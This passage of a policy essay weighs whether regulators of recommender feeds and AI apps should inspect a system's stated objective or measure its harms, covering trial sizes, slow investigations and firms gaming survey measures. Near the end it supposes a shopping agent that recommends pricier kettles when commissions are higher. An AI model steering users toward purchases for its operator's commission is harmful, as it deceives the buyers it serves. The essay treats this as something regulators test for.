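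Engineers need to know what a system optimises, so a company that renamed watch time would still have to record the minutes, show them on its dashboards and use them to decide which changes to keep. Those records are hard to falsify without disrupting the engineers' work, and an investigator who can read them doesn't have to accept the company's label. I think the fair comparison is between inspectors with different powers.

 

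An official who can read only public material will find it easier to verify a system's use than its objective. One who can demand test records may find the objective easier to verify, because those records show what the provider did to the product rather than what it says about the product in a manual.

The law could also be worded to require companies to list every measure that affects training, ranking or the choice between versions, across the whole product, whatever the measure is called. Inspectors could then test whether a suspicious measure is a stand-in for another. For example, if a "quality score" never distinguishes between clips that people watch for the same number of minutes, it is effectively a measure of watch time.

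### Measuring effects instead

Regulators could avoid these disputes by ignoring objectives and acting on measured harm, as Lubin and Gilbert propose. Some critics of European regulation also want it to rely more on measured harm. The think tank ICLE, for example, faults the Digital Markets Act for not "anchoring intervention in measurable consumer harm".

A rule about effects would also cover harm that no document mentions. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk doesn't need to tell programmers to favour the political right, because X's model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Researchers would have to test this claim by measuring which posts people see, because searching the code for an instruction couldn't test it.

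Proving that a system causes a rare harm takes a very large trial. Suppose a change to a feed raises the share of users with a serious sleep problem from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. On a platform with 45 million users, that is 45,000 more people. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only the platform could easily run a trial of that size, so a regulator who ignored objectives would still depend on the company's internal experiments.

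Investigations are also slow. The Commission's case against TikTok still has no final decision. A platform can change its weights in an afternoon, so a finding about a feed's effects may apply to a formula the company has already replaced. Franck and Peitz see a similar difficulty in competition law, where control after the fact works better for a single act than for a ranking that a platform keeps redesigning.

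The chosen measure can also become a target. If a regulator judged companion apps by a two-question survey about depression, a company could look for ways to improve the answers without helping users, such as asking the questions just after a cheerful conversation. Independent researchers would therefore have to choose when to ask the questions, and vary them.

Pressure can lead a company to change its apps before anyone has established what its feed maximises. According to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, but agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced almost all of the US states' attorneys general.

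Some harms take longer to measure than others. A tester can find out in minutes whether a shopping agent recommends more expensive kettles when the commission on them is higher, and the regulator needs no other evidence. Lost sleep and dependence take months to measure. For those harms, evidence about the objective is most useful at the start, because it can justify ordering a trial before the harm is proved. If a company's records show that it keeps whatever changes raise late-night viewing, a regulator could require it to measure its users' sleep and pay for independent researchers to check the result.
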